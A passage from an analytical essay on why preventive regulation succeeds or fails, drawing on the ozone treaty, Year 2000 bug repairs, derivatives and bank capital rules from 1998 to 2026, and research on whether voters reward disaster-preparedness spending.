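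Others thought DuPont wanted the profits from substitutes. Greenpeace quotes Mostafa Tolba, then head of the United Nations Environment Programme, as saying the industry backed the treaty because its patents on CFCs had run out and new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part, but the rest of the commercial argument is strong. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories and low margins. Companies expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large firms had the skills and capital to make them.

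Customers would not pay the higher prices of CFC substitutes while CFCs remained legal, so the market for substitutes depended on a rule. Once everyone had to switch, most buyers would barely notice the extra cost. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, for example, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9.

But profit alone does not explain the timing. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, yet it fought the EPA's proposal in 1980. That proposal would have bound only American producers, which had already lost about 20% of the world market to foreign rivals after the aerosol ban, whereas a treaty would also bind the Europeans. By 1986 DuPont also expected strict rules whatever it did. The EPA was calling for an 85% cut, and Steed and the Alliance's director believed that harsh domestic regulation was coming unless the industry acted first.

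The most likely explanation combines the three. The ozone hole and the new evidence made regulation probable, and the market for substitutes made international regulation attractive to DuPont. The issue then moved towards what Wilson calls client politics, since a few producers stood to gain and everyone who bought a refrigerator shared the cost. Falkner (2005) likewise argues that companies helped shape the ozone rules through their technology choices, rather than simply obeying governments.

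DuPont kept resisting particular deadlines after it had accepted the principle. In January 1990 it warned that ending production by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects failed industry predictions. A year later its executives were urging the EPA to speed up. The profits were also smaller than the company had hoped. Electronics firms started cleaning their circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them, and Congress taxed windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe still advise regulators to look for firms within an industry that would gain from a rule. That is one reason to watch for divisions among AI companies.

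### The Year 2000 bug

Early programmers stored years as two digits because memory was expensive. In the early 1960s it cost about $1 per byte, roughly the space for one character, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many programmers assumed their systems would not last until 2000, but companies kept using them. *Y2K cost savings will prove expensive* gives the example of calculating the time from July 1998 to July 2005. The correct answer is seven years, but a computer using only "98" and "05" might get 93 years or minus seven. Such an error could make a bill or a pension wrong. Analysts also worried about chips built into lifts, vehicles and factory equipment, which were much harder to repair than ordinary software.

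Congress held its first hearing on the Year 2000 bug in April 1996. The federal government eventually spent about $8.5bn on it, and the Commerce Department estimated total American spending at about $100bn. Private companies paid most of that total. General Motors expected to spend $890m and AT&T $900m. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from about $300bn to $500bn.

No federal law required companies in general to repair their computers. The Senate committee explained in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that there was too little time for top-down regulation outside industries that already had strict regulators, such as finance. The government relied largely on disclosure instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, reminded listed companies that fraud laws covered what they told investors about the bug, and took action against brokers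 who failed to report on their preparations.

A company that described its faults or gave others advice might later be sued over what it had said. A 1998 law therefore limited liability for statements made in good faith. The broader Y2K Act of July 1999 was meant to discourage frivolous lawsuits and get companies to fix problems before going to court.

The Year 2000 effort is therefore better evidence that people can act on rare technical risks than that preventive rules can overcome industry opposition. No general duty was imposed on companies that they might have fought, and they gained protection from lawsuits, which many industries would welcome whether or not they had a risk to prevent.

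Most systems kept working on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee counted hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and a degraded spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption. *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) reported that safety systems had failed at ten nuclear power stations worldwide. The committee's later summary mentions only non-safety problems at one plant, so the earlier report may have been exaggerated.

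### Successful prevention leaves nothing to see

People would expect a quiet day if the repairs had worked, and also if the bug had never been dangerous. Suppose an observer in 1999 thinks there is a 50% chance that the bug is dangerous, and that if it is, repairs would prevent a disaster 95% of the time. After a quiet day in a country that made the repairs, the observer should lower this estimate only to 49%. Suppose another country repairs nothing, and a dangerous bug would have an 80% chance of causing a disaster there. A quiet day in that country should lower the estimate from 50% to 17%. A quiet day in countries that had spent little was therefore much more informative about the danger than one in countries that had spent a lot.

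In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent preparing for the Year 2000 bug was wasted. He points out that Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and that Italians repaired only critical systems. Much of eastern Europe did almost nothing. None of these countries suffered serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries that had not prepared. In his view, most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, and only systems that had to run without interruption needed a vigorous effort in advance.

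Defenders of the spending replied that the comparison was unfair. Critics often cited £1.6m for Italy, but Goodwin reports that this covered only the coordination office and left out billions spent by government departments and businesses. Russia did spend little, but it depended less on computers, and organisations there switched to manual work or set their clocks back. The Senate committee added that countries that started late could use American tools and experience. Quiggin answered that Australia should then have waited and copied others too, which is a fair point for one country, but they could not all have waited.

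Stephen Horn, who led the hearings in the House of Representatives, argued that boards of directors would not have allowed companies to waste hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000)). Quiggin replies, persuasively, that a manager who skipped the repairs and then suffered a failure would face blame and perhaps a lawsuit, while one who spent too much could credit the repairs when nothing went wrong. Even directors who were careful with money might therefore have approved too much spending.

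The best evidence of overspending comes from the Senate committee, although it judged the effort justified. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. But a manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Goodwin that its tills and much of its supply chain would have stopped without the repairs. He had an interest in defending the work, but he also knew the systems. Both accounts can be true, since the large ordering and payment systems probably needed repair and most lifts did not. The research firm IDC estimated the worldwide waste at $70bn, about a fifth of its estimate of total spending, as the journalist Chris Barton reported.

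Governments made little effort to find out whether the Year 2000 repairs had been worth their cost. Quiggin found that Australia's official account of its programme, which cost an estimated A$12bn, was a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits. People who had paid for the repairs did not want to hear that they had wasted their money, and few others cared after 1 January 2000 had passed.

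The same problem affects the ozone treaty, because nobody can identify the people who would have developed skin cancer without it. The EPA has estimated that the treaty will have prevented about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, objects in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* that researchers have never measured the long-term rise in ultraviolet radiation that the agency predicted. But a successful treaty would have prevented most of that rise, so the lack of a measured rise is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems. Even if the EPA's 1988 estimate of the benefits was 100 times too high, the treaty would still have been worth its cost.

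Efforts to protect ozone also had an advantage over Year 2000 repairs because scientists could observe the damage directly. They measured falling ozone before the phase-out, and in 1987 they flew aircraft over Antarctica and detected the form of chlorine that linked the loss to CFCs. Programmers had no comparable measurement of the combined effects of leaving their systems unrepaired.

### Where the chain broke

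Both cases differed from the five firms in the worked example, but in different ways.

| | Worked example | Ozone | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| When harm would come | 1% chance each year | Gradually, over decades | Largely around a known date |
| Who would bear the loss | Mostly other people | Mostly other people | Mostly the firms themselves |
| Who caused the risk | Five firms | A few large producers | Almost every organisation with computers |
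| The remedy | A cost with little gain to the firm | Substitutes that producers could sell | Repairs to the firm's own systems |

The fixed date of the Year 2000 bug changed the incentives of both politicians and managers. In the worked example, a politician who blocks the rule will probably leave office before any accident. But President Clinton's term ran until January 2001, so he could be sure he would be in office when the computers either worked or failed. Managers could not leave the problem to a successor for long either.

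Firms would also have borne most of the losses themselves. A retailer whose tills stopped would lose its own sales, so it did not need a law to make repairs worthwhile. A company's own repairs could not fully protect it, because it could still fail if its bank or power supplier had not made theirs. Industries partly addressed this risk by checking one another. For example, telephone companies assessed the electricity industry, and banks assessed the telephone companies.

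There were few CFC producers, so they organised easily against the EPA in 1980, as Olson would have expected. After DuPont changed its mind, the small number of producers also meant that Steed had only a few other companies to persuade. The number of firms therefore mattered less than whether they expected to profit from the rule.

Substitutes for CFCs were not yet ready for sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 DuPont and its rival Allied-Signal expected at least five more years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. But the industry had already conceded that it could develop substitutes, which made a phase-out much harder to oppose. The sources of greenhouse gases were not so easy to replace. Sunstein notes that American companies strongly supported the Montreal Protocol but sharply opposed the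 Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, which according to influential studies would cost the United States far more than the country would gain.

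## Derivatives and bank rules, 1998 to 2026

In 1998 an American regulator asked whether the fast-growing market in private financial contracts called derivatives needed stricter rules. More powerful officials and the industry resisted, and in 2000 Congress barred most oversight of the market. Some of these contracts later worsened the 2008 financial crisis. The firms that sold them lacked two reasons other companies had to want prevention. They had no safer substitute to sell, as the makers of CFCs did, and they would not bear most of the damage themselves, as companies facing the Year 2000 bug would have.

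### How a seller of protection fails

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects deposits from both. Others, called over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, are private contracts between two parties. In a swap, for example, a company with a variable-rate loan might agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the variable one. If either party goes bankrupt, the other bears the loss.

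A credit default swap works much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. But the buyer does not have to own the bond, and before 2008 the seller did not have to hold the reserves required of an insurer.

Suppose a firm with $20m in capital sells protection on $1bn of mortgage bonds for 0.3% a year, or $3m. In an ordinary year it pays no claims and distributes the $3m to its staff and shareholders. Each year there is a 2% chance of a housing crash that would cut the bonds' value by a tenth and leave the firm owing $100m. The firm has an 82% chance of lasting ten years without a crash, and by then it will have collected $30m and will look sound. When a crash comes, it pays $20m and fails, and the buyers of the protection lose the other $80m they are owed.

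Claims average $2m a year, so the fee seems adequate. But the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can lose only its own $20m. Its expected loss is therefore $0.4m a year, and it would still gain by charging $1m. A careful rival with enough capital to pay every claim would have to charge more, and customers who could not tell the two firms apart would choose the cheaper one.

The firm could fail before any borrower defaulted, because many contracts require the seller to hand over cash as security when the bonds' market price falls. If the price fell 5%, the firm would have to find $50m at once.

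### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business has more influence over issues that fewer voters follow. He studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little to gain from it. Politicians and most journalists deferred to the managers, who understood it better. Executive pay, by contrast, made voters angry, which gave politicians a reason to overrule the same managers.

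Capture theory treats an industry's advantage as fairly permanent. Culpepper expects a lobby to win while an issue has low salience and to lose much of its advantage when salience rises, even if its money and organisation have not changed. This prediction can be tested only if salience is measured separately from the result, because otherwise an issue could be classed as low-salience just because business won.

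### Born's request for comment

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. In 1993 it exempted most swaps from its rules, except those against fraud and manipulation. On 7 May 1998, under its chair, Brooksley Born, it asked for comments on whether the exemptions still made sense.

The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) put the face value of outstanding interest-rate and currency contracts at $28.7tn in mid-1997, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Face value overstates the sums at risk, but the contracts' estimated market value was still more than $860bn. The document listed ten areas for possible change, including capital, record-keeping and clearing. The CFTC proposed no rule, invited arguments for both looser and tighter regulation, and promised that any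 new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt replied the same day in a *Joint Statement* (1998). They expressed "grave concerns", questioned whether the CFTC had authority over these contracts, and said they were prepared to seek legislation. The dispute had begun privately at an April meeting, which the government watchdog group POGO describes in *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*.

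Their best argument was that CFTC rules could cast doubt on whether existing swaps were legally enforceable. Under the law at the time, most futures contracts were illegal unless they traded on an exchange, and courts might refuse to enforce those that didn't. The SEC told Congress that the CFTC could impose a full set of rules on swaps only by treating them as futures or commodity options. A company losing money on a swap might then argue in court that the contract had never been valid. The CFTC had said that all existing exemptions remained in force, which reduced this danger but could not stop a losing party from making the argument.

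The SIA (1998), a trade association for securities firms, made a related argument, writing that Congress had reserved the decision about swaps for itself. According to InvestmentNews, Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, complained that the document had the "distinct flavor" of costly regulation and that three agencies with more expertise disagreed with the CFTC. In July, Born (1998) warned the House in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* that a bill to restrain her agency would stop it from acting in a market emergency. Six days later, she raised similar objections in the Senate to the Treasury's draft.

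Quiet politics fits this dispute well in one respect, since the dispute took place in hearings and comment letters and opponents repeatedly questioned who had the expertise to decide. But the most effective opponents were officials, and their opposition can be explained without supposing that the industry had bought them. Greenspan distrusted most financial regulation on principle, and Rubin had spent 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The legal scholar James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" when regulators come to see the world as the industry does.

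### The near-miss of September 1998

The CFTC (1998) extended its deadline for comments to 13 October. Before that date, the market gave a demonstration of the risk.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, which is a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. Two of its partners had won the Nobel prize in economics. The fund had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own and held derivatives with a face value of roughly $1.4tn. When Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, prices moved against nearly all the fund's positions at once, and it lost more than $4bn that year. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the main firms it traded with, and 14 of them put in $3.6bn to prevent a disorderly collapse.

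Congress reacted by barring the CFTC in October from making new rules on swaps until the end of the following March. The chairmen of the two congressional agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, also asked for a study by the President's Working Group, made up of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. A later Senate Agriculture Committee hearing shows that they were worried both about LTCM and about the CFTC regulating the market on its own. The group reported in November 1999, after Born had left office, and unanimously recommended excluding most of these contracts from the CFTC's authority.

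LTCM's crisis resembled a focusing event because it was sudden and suggested that worse might come, but three things limited its effect. First, the banks paid for the rescue, so no taxpayer lost money and no ordinary family lost its savings. Second, officials could blame the fund's borrowing and the banks that had lent to it freely, without blaming derivatives rules. That was reasonable, and the Working Group's report on LTCM concentrated on excessive borrowing. Third, the bill that was ready to pass would have loosened oversight, and Born had only a list of questions, not a proposal to tighten it.

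People also tend to misread near-misses. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants rated the manager of a space mission that escaped failure by luck almost as highly as one whose mission succeeded. People can likewise take a successful rescue as proof that the market can handle a crisis on its own. In 1998 the fund's trading partners were few enough to meet in one room and solvent enough to pay for the rescue, but neither was true ten years later.

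### The 2000 Act and the growth of the market

In October 2000, the House voted 377 to 4 for a bill that broadly followed the Working Group's report. Congress enacted a later version, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, that December as part of a large spending bill, which the Senate approved without a recorded vote. The Act excluded most OTC derivatives between large or wealthy parties from the CFTC's authority. It left the SEC little more than its powers against fraud, and it preempted state gambling laws that might have made some of the contracts unenforceable.

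Culpepper would expect a vote of 377 to 4 on a technical measure that the industry wanted and voters ignored. But such a vote would also be natural if nearly every expert had thought the measure sensible, and many did.

The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, has broader figures for the market than the CFTC's. It put the face value of OTC derivatives at $72tn in June 1998, $95tn at the end of 2000 and more than $670tn in mid-2008. Credit default swaps grew from about $6tn at the end of 2004 to $58tn three years later. The 2000 Act cannot explain all of this growth, since the market was already growing quickly before it passed and also grew in London, where it did not apply.

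### AIG and the crisis of 2008

A unit of AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, sold credit default swaps. At the end of 2007 these swaps protected buyers against losses on more than $500bn of assets, including $78bn of securities built largely from home loans. In August of that year the head of the unit had told investors that he could not imagine a realistic scenario in which it would lose a dollar on the swaps.

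AIG failed much as the small firm in the example did. As the housing market fell, the buyers of protection demanded tens of billions of dollars in collateral, well before most of the insured securities had defaulted. Meanwhile, AIG's insurance companies were losing money by lending out their bonds and investing the cash they received in mortgage securities. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85bn. Government support eventually reached $182bn. The government made a profit, but few people knew in 2008 that it would.

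The politics then changed as Culpepper predicts. Taxpayers were supporting AIG, and in March 2009 they learned that it was paying $165m in bonuses to the unit responsible for its losses on swaps. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act over strong opposition from banks. The act required clearing houses to guarantee most standard swaps, required dealers to register and report their trades, and led to rules on deposits for swaps that clearing houses did not guarantee. Born had asked about most of these measures in her document 12 years earlier.

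The industry kept some of its influence. Commercial companies that used swaps to reduce their own risks had a good case for an exemption from clearing, and they won one. Congress also left several hundred detailed rules to the regulators, on questions such as how to calculate the deposit on an uncleared swap. Voters could not follow these questions as they could the broader fight over whether to regulate Wall Street.

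### Whether earlier rules would have prevented the crisis

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crisis. Its January 2011 report called the 2000 Act a key turning point on the way there, but only the six Democratic appointees endorsed the report. Three Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, replied that weak American regulation could not be the main explanation, because countries with quite different rules had housing bubbles and bank failures at the same time. The fourth Republican appointee, Peter Wallison, blamed federal housing policy for encouraging risky loans.

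Wallison also pointed to the credit default swaps written on Lehman. After its bankruptcy, sellers of protection settled about $72bn of contracts with net payments of only about $5bn, because most firms had both bought and sold protection. The economist René Stulz reached a similar view in a 2010 article, and doubted that moving credit default swaps onto exchanges would have prevented the crisis. The legal scholar Lynn Stout, however, argued in 2011 that the 2000 Act had made the losses possible by removing an old legal barrier to enforcing purely speculative bets.

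The dissenters are right that derivatives rules would not have stopped lenders from making bad mortgage loans or banks from relying on overnight borrowing. Their argument is weaker for AIG. A rule requiring its unit to deposit just 5% upfront on the $78bn of mortgage contracts would have tied up almost $4bn, enough to make AIG reconsider a business that earned small fees. Reports of trades could also have shown regulators how much risk one company had accumulated. But nobody knows whether the CFTC would have written such a rule. The market figures in its 1998 document covered interest-rate and currency contracts, which caused little of the trouble ten years later.

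Earlier rules would therefore probably have made the crisis smaller without preventing it. That would still have been a large benefit, but it is weaker support for Born's reputation as the official who could have averted the crisis.

### Why rules weaken after a crisis

The legal scholar John Coffee used Olson's theory of groups in a 2012 article on Dodd-Frank to argue that financial regulation follows a "regulatory sine curve". After a crash, public anger briefly outweighs the industry's better organisation, and Congress passes strict laws. Then the public loses interest, while companies keep lobbying for exceptions. Roberta Romano, another legal scholar, drew the opposite lesson from the same history. She thinks lawmakers in a crisis act before they understand its causes, so their laws should expire unless Congress renews them. If she is right, some later loosening corrects mistakes.

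In December 2014, in an early retreat from Dodd-Frank, Congress repealed most of a provision that would have made banks move their riskier derivatives into separate companies. The New York Times had reported that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier version of the repeal. Lawmakers again used a spending bill to pass the change. This time Senator Elizabeth Warren drew national attention to the clause, but it passed anyway because opponents could not get a separate vote on it, and blocking the whole bill meant risking a government shutdown.

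Dodd-Frank had also applied stricter federal supervision to every bank with at least $50bn in assets. In May 2018 a new law raised the threshold to $250bn and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to keep for banks with between $100bn and $250bn. Supporters presented it mainly as relief for small and regional banks, and 50 members of the Democratic caucuses in the House and Senate voted for it. They had a case, as even Barney Frank, one of the two lawmakers the 2010 Act is named after, thought $50bn was too low, although by then he was a director of Signature Bank, which stood to benefit.

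The requirement to clear standard swaps survived. Clearing houses now guarantee about three-quarters of outstanding interest-rate contracts. Large dealers had already paid for the systems, and many came to prefer clearing, so there was much less pressure to repeal the requirement.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their deposits. Its chief executive asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50bn threshold. Shearman & Sterling, a law firm, notes that the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and that the 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's later changes meant it faced lighter capital, liquidity and supervisory requirements.

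SVB had put much of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. The lighter rules let it leave about $2.5bn of those losses out of its regulatory capital. Most of the losses, about $15bn at the end of 2022, were on bonds that SVB intended to hold until they matured, and even the stricter rules would have left those out. After SVB announced a loss on 8 March 2023, customers withdrew $42bn in a day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Signature failed two days later. The government protected all deposits at both banks, including those above the insured limit.

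The Federal Reserve's own review blamed SVB's collapse on bad management, weaker rules and lax supervision (Fortune, 2023). It estimated that under the old liquidity rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. That shortfall would have been an early warning, though no liquidity rule could have covered the withdrawals of the following March. Supervisors already had plenty of warning. According to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*, they had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times as many as at its peers.

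The explanation is now in dispute. Michelle Bowman, who has led supervision at the Federal Reserve since 2025, has ordered another study, and the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first one as internal, hurried and limited in scope. In June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter objecting that the consultants she hired had close links to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 changes. Bowman voted for those changes. Whichever side is right about SVB, whoever controls the official account of a failure has some influence over which rule it seems to justify.

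### The capital rules of 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, four months after SVB failed, regulators proposed stricter capital rules. Capital is the money a bank has from its shareholders rather than from lenders and depositors, and it absorbs losses first. The plan, which Michael Barr led at the Federal Reserve, would have raised requirements by up to 20% at some banks. It would have applied to every bank with at least $100bn in assets, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*.

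The banks fought it in public with television advertisements, some during football games, warning that the rules would make mortgages and business loans more expensive. They drew public attention to a technical rule because they had a message that appealed to households, an approach the political scientist Eileen Keller calls "noisy business politics". Culpepper, by contrast, expects business to prefer silence. In 2024 Barr offered to cut the increase roughly in half but still could not get his plan adopted. Schroeder reports in *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent leur plan* that dozens of Democrats in Congress had joined Republicans in pressing for changes.

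SVB's failure had been front-page news, but attention went to the bank run rather than to how banks calculate capital. No depositor lost money, because of a rescue that other banks paid for through the deposit insurance fund. Few voters therefore had a loss to connect with the rule, much as after LTCM, so the publicity did little to help it.

By 2026, regulators were instead proposing to reduce bank capital requirements. The March proposals passed 6–1, with Barr opposed, and *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) gives the Federal Reserve staff's estimates for them.

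| Change | Stage in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total borrowing at the largest banks | Final since November 2025 | Requirement falls by under 2% for whole groups and 28% for their main banks |
| Yearly stress tests | Final since September 2026 | Regulators average results over two years and invite comment on their models |
| Risk-based capital rules | Final vote expected by the end of the year | Requirement falls by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional ones and 7.8% for smaller ones |
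| Dollar thresholds for stricter rules | Under consideration | Thresholds would rise automatically every five years |

The 28% figure is less alarming than it looks because other limits generally stop the groups from paying that money out to shareholders (Federal Reserve, 2025). The March cuts are modest too. If a bank must have $10 of capital for every $100 of assets, a 4.8% cut leaves $9.52, so the bank could still absorb a loss of about 9.5% of its assets. Each cut of that size would get little news coverage, but six in a row would reduce the $10 to $7.44.

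Regulators disagree about whether the changes are wise. Bowman argues that excessive requirements on low-risk lending push it out of regulated banks, which could leave the financial system no safer. Barr called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the eight largest banks would save around $60bn (Schroeder, 2026, *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*). A Federal Reserve official put the reduction for all banks at $20bn to $21bn (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). The lower figure excludes the stress tests and the borrowing limit, which may explain part of the gap.

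Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, has filed a lawsuit accusing Bowman of secretly meeting bank chiefs to shape the proposals. Perera (2026) reports in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* that the Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the case because the rules are not yet final.

Half a dozen bank executives told Schroeder that they wanted Democratic votes on the Federal Reserve's board, so that a later majority would find the easing harder to reverse. By December, bankers and lawyers expected few changes to the final text, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). They were still asking regulators to drop a charge on unused credit lines, because a bank can cancel these at any time. Regulators answer that a bank might not cancel them in a panic.

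## Whether voters reward prevention

Few voters followed the fights over derivatives and bank capital, so those cases cannot show how voters treat a politician who visibly protects them. Flood defences are a better test because nearly everyone understands what a levee is for and the US government records its disaster spending by county.

Voters can approve of prevention without becoming more likely to vote for the politician who provided it. A politician worried about re-election cares mainly about the votes. Researchers have found strong approval of prevention among Americans but little sign that it wins votes, and they disagree about why.

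### Disaster spending and votes, 1988 to 2004

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties. They distinguished relief spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness spending beforehand, such as flood control or hurricane planning. In 2008 dollars, natural disasters did about $16.5bn of damage a year, and the government spent $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m on preparedness.

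Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual. Simply comparing counties would be misleading, because a farming county may receive more crop aid and also lean towards one party. They therefore used county fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything about a county that stays the same, and year fixed effects, which remove national influences such as the state of the economy. They also allowed for disaster damage and the party's previous share of the vote.

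Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.77 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party. Across the country, 1% more relief over four years would have cost about $122m and gained the party 0.0045 points, or 4,500 of some 100 million votes, at about $27,000 a vote.

Preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, and the best estimate was slightly below zero. In a preliminary analysis of Senate elections, the estimated effect was also near zero, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive.

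These figures do not rule out a small reward. At the top of the 95% confidence range, 1% more preparedness spending would have gained about 700 votes. Because the preparedness budget was so small, the extra 1% would have cost only about $8m, or roughly $11,500 a vote, which is less than the cost per vote of relief. The study is therefore good evidence that presidents gained few votes from preparedness, but weaker evidence that a dollar spent on it wins fewer votes than a dollar spent on relief.

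### What a dollar of preparedness was worth

Voters would have little reason to reward preparedness if it did not work. To find out whether it did, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, counting only the three years before each election. They allowed for earlier damage, because a county that has just had an unusually bad cycle will probably have a milder one next. The calculation has four steps:

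1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47.0bn per cycle, so 0.105% of it was $49.4m.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670m, so 1% of it was $6.7m.
4. Dividing $49.4m by $6.7m gives $7.37 of damage avoided for each dollar spent.

The $7.37 is the saving in a single election cycle, but a levee lasts longer. Healy and Malhotra assumed that protection wears out by 6% a year, and they used an interest rate of 4% to convert later savings into today's money. Over a four-year cycle, these rates compound to 26% and 17%, so each cycle's saving is worth about 68% of the one before. In today's money, the first cycle's saving is worth $5.00, the second $3.39 and the third $2.30, and the savings from all cycles add up to about $15.

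The $15 estimate is imprecise, since the 95% range for the first step implies a total between about $3 and $27. Even $3 would be a good return on a dollar. The $15 is also an average, so if the government funds the most urgent projects first, the next one will save less. With that caveat, Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending one more dollar per person before the 2000 election, or $291m, would have left the country about $4bn better off.

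### Five possible reasons

Healy and Malhotra considered five reasons why voters might reward relief but not preparedness, and were able to test four of them.

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters prefer payments to themselves over public works | Separate payments to individuals from collective spending | Only relief paid to individuals won votes |
| Voters do not notice preparedness | Check whether large projects win votes | They did not |
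| Voters cannot tell which president was responsible | Count only projects begun and finished in one term | Still no reward |
| Voters are shortsighted | Compare spending in the last year with spending over three years | Similar effects |
| Voters cannot picture the damage that would otherwise have occurred | None | Unknown |

The evidence was strongest for a preference for personal payments. Relief that went to a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness spending did. Voters' apparent preference for relief over prevention may therefore be partly a preference for personal payments over community spending. Healy and Malhotra could not check whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to them personally, because only 0.4% of preparedness money was paid to individuals.

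Their other tests weakened the remaining explanations without ruling them out. They had no data on news coverage, and a project's cost is a poor measure of how many people notice it. The test for shortsightedness found that voters gave as much credit for relief paid two or three years before an election as for relief paid in the final year, but it did not measure how much voters care about a flood that may be ten years away.

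One programme suggests that voters may reward prevention more when they can see it. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1m each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democratic share of the vote shifted 1.9 points more in the party's favour in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this evidence only suggestive, because other differences between the counties might explain it.

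### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra studied votes and concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people for their opinions directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. Neither sample was random, though the researchers weighted the answers. The final version of the paper appeared in the Journal of Politics in April 2026.

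When asked whether the government should put prevention or relief first, 69% of respondents chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The first survey took place during the coronavirus pandemic, which might have inflated the result. By 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice as much as support for relief had fallen, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention.

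People sometimes give the answer they think sounds responsible. To check for this, the researchers first asked respondents what came to mind when they thought about disaster spending, without mentioning prevention. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief.

The researchers also tested whether opposing arguments would change people's minds. Respondents read nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first, in random order. Those who had read only the case for prevention rated their support for that priority at 0.80 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while those who had also read the case for relief rated it at 0.72. Support for putting relief first fell from 0.61 to 0.55 when respondents had also read the case for prevention, so prevention's lead narrowed only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17.

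In the part of the survey closest to an election, each respondent judged four versions of a governor seeking re-election, who had increased spending on prevention, relief, both or neither. Respondents learned that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

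The experiment shows that people are willing to reward prevention when they are told about it. It is much weaker evidence about real elections, in which voters may never hear about the spending and have many other things to consider. Beyond the spending, respondents knew almost nothing about the governor except whether they were supposed to have voted for him or her last time.

### The same answers, read two ways

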